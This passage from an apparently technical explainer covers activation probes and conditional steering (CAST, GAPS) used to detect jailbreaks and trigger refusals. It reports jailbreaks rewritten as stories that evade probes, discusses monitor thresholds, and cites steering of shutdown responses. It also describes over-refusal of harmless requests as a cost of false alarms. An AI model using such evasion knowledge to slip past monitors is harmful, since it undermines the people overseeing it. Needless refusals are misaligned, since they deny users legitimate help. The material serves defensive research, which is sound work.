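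When Kramár and colleagues changed only how the linear probe combined its token scores, replacing the overall average with the highest value of a moving average, the probe missed just 1.7% of long attacks. But it also flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn security chats. The linear direction evidently carried the information needed to detect attacks, but taking the maximum gave harmless text too many chances to trigger the detector.

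Linear probes may also be able to perform better than the linear results suggest. On a separate group of datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings designed for larger probes.

Multi-turn attacks remained difficult because the harmful purpose emerges gradually. The training data contained only 41 of them, so more examples might help.

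#### Attacks and thresholds

The selected probe did well on known jailbreaks but missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these stories, and an automated check confirmed that the resulting answers were still harmful. The attacking model had one attempt per request and no feedback from the detector, so a determined attacker could probably do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

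Part of the miss rate is deliberate, because they set the threshold by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. When they raised the weight to 50, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 70% of the story attacks.

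#### When to call the language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language-model classifier. Prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and those in between go to the language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. Using the language model only for intermediate scores saves computation but leaves false alarms with high probe scores uncorrected.

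The probe alone costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier. Combining it with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. The error bars overlap considerably, so the evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for the lower error.

### What trained probes reveal about contrast vectors

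Both systems show that activations contain enough information for useful detection at scale. Both use probes trained for detection, so they don't show that a steering vector would detect attacks equally well. The best direction for detection can differ from the best direction for steering.

Both probes differ from a typical contrast vector. Anthropic's is linear, but it uses activations from every layer, while a contrast vector usually comes from one. The selected Gemini probe passes activations through a neural network first, so its score isn't a projection along any fixed direction. Neither team tested whether its probe could steer the model.

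A fair test would run a plain mean difference through the same procedure, with the same examples, token averaging and false positive rate. If it caught nearly as many attacks, the direction and the rules around it would explain most of the detector's performance. If it caught far fewer, the extra training would be essential.

Probes also need maintenance that text classifiers largely avoid. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so updating that model can make them out of date. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists this as a separate problem from accuracy on new prompts.

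### Conditional activation steering

A detector can also control when a model is steered. Adding a refusal vector for every request makes a model refuse harmless ones too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered a small Qwen model this way, and it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, CAST, adds the refusal vector only if a second vector indicates that the request is harmful. With CAST, the model answered the question, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

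The edit is:

h′ = h + f × αv

The refusal vector is v, and the switch f is 1 if the activation meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Once f is 1, the system adds v to the model's activations for the rest of the reply.

To set the switch, CAST projects the activation onto a condition vector c and measures the cosine similarity between the activation and that projection. This works out as:

|h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

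The basic formula takes an absolute value, so it ignores which way the activation points along c. If c is (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection, which compresses large entries. They then run a search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether harmful prompts should score above or below the threshold. For the Hermes 2 Pro model, the rule was to refuse when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048, so a high score indicated a harmless prompt.

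CAST uses one vector to detect harmful prompts and another to steer the model. Lee and colleagues made both from contrasting examples, using the first principal component instead of the mean difference. For the condition vector, which detects, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, averaging over all the tokens in each prompt. For the refusal vector, which steers, they compared the openings of refusals with the openings of helpful answers.

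The table gives refusal rates before and after adding CAST:

| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

These improvements are large on an even mix of prompts, but the results are less favourable when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, the Hermes figures imply that the system would refuse 64 more attacks and about 14,000 more harmless requests. The threshold search makes this worse, because it maximised the F1 score on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A threshold for live use would have to be much stricter.

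The harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so the experiment didn't test prompts from new sources. In *False Sense of Security*, probes trained with Alpaca as their harmless examples did badly on other sources, and CAST's condition vector could have the same weakness.

CAST can combine several conditions. Lee and colleagues made a model refuse if a request involved either hate speech or legal advice. They could also reverse a comparison to restrict a model to one subject, for example by making it refuse everything except health questions. This worked better for subjects that were more distinct from the others.

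### Choosing which entries to steer

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, build on CAST and on DSAS, a similar method that uses a probe's output to vary the steering strength. Both methods decide when to steer but then add the whole vector. GAPS also decides which of the activation's entries to change, using two tests:

- The first test happens before the model is in use. It keeps an entry only if its values reliably distinguish wanted from unwanted text. With 700 examples of each, the entry's AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.
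- The second test happens at every generated token. It fits a bell curve to the entry's values in each kind of text, and steers the entry only if its current value fits the unwanted curve better.

Suppose unwanted text has an average activation of (4, 2), wanted text averages (1, 5), and all the curves have the same width. The steering vector is (1, 5) − (4, 2) = (−3, 3). If the current activation is (4.2, 4.8), adding the whole vector gives (1.2, 7.8), which puts the second entry far above its wanted-text average of 5. GAPS doesn't change the second entry because 4.8 is already close to 5, so the result is (1.2, 4.8).

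Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU to fall by at most 3%. The table gives the share of toxic continuations:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
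| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the gain came from the second test, which beat the first in seven of eight comparisons when Fereidouni and colleagues used each alone. The figures are the best results within the budget from a range of steering strengths, so they may slightly overstate how well the tests work. The experiments didn't include attackers trying to avoid the tests.

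The second test in GAPS assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally common, which is wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose an entry averages 1 in wanted text and 4 in unwanted text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. GAPS steers any value above 2.5. If the test assumed that only 1% of text was unwanted, the cut-off would rise to about 4.03, and GAPS would not steer the entry in about half of the unwanted cases. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest assuming a lower share of unwanted text for mostly harmless traffic and a higher one when attacks are likely, but they didn't test either.

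### How detection errors change the reply

If CAST misses an attack, it doesn't add the refusal vector, and the model's own training is the only protection left. Even if CAST detects the attack, the model may still answer because the refusal vector may be too weak for that prompt. The 9–17% of harmful prompts that the three models still answered could include both kinds of failure.

The effect of a false alarm depends on the vector. Adding a refusal vector causes a needless refusal, which the user can at least see. A vector for tone or subject may change a harmless answer in ways that nobody notices. False alarms are most dangerous when the rule subtracts the refusal vector, as Lee and colleagues did to make models answer certain categories of request. The model could then comply with a request that it would have correctly refused.

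CAST's switch stays on after it triggers, so one mistake can affect the whole reply. GAPS repeats its second test at every token, so it can stop steering after a mistake or start late if a reply turns toxic. Mistaken steering can still have a lasting effect, because any word it changes becomes part of the text the model continues.

A system can limit the damage from steering by making the smallest edit that works. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier checks whether a prompt is about shutting the model down. If it is, the system tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

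Even an accurate detector can make results worse if the intervention does too much harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could reduce task success. At the rates in the opening example, steering every flagged request would affect 9,999 harmless replies. If steering ruined a tenth of them, the system would lose about 1,000 good replies to stop at most 95 attacks. An independent second check before steering would cut that loss to about ten replies, and the system could still stop up to 90 attacks.
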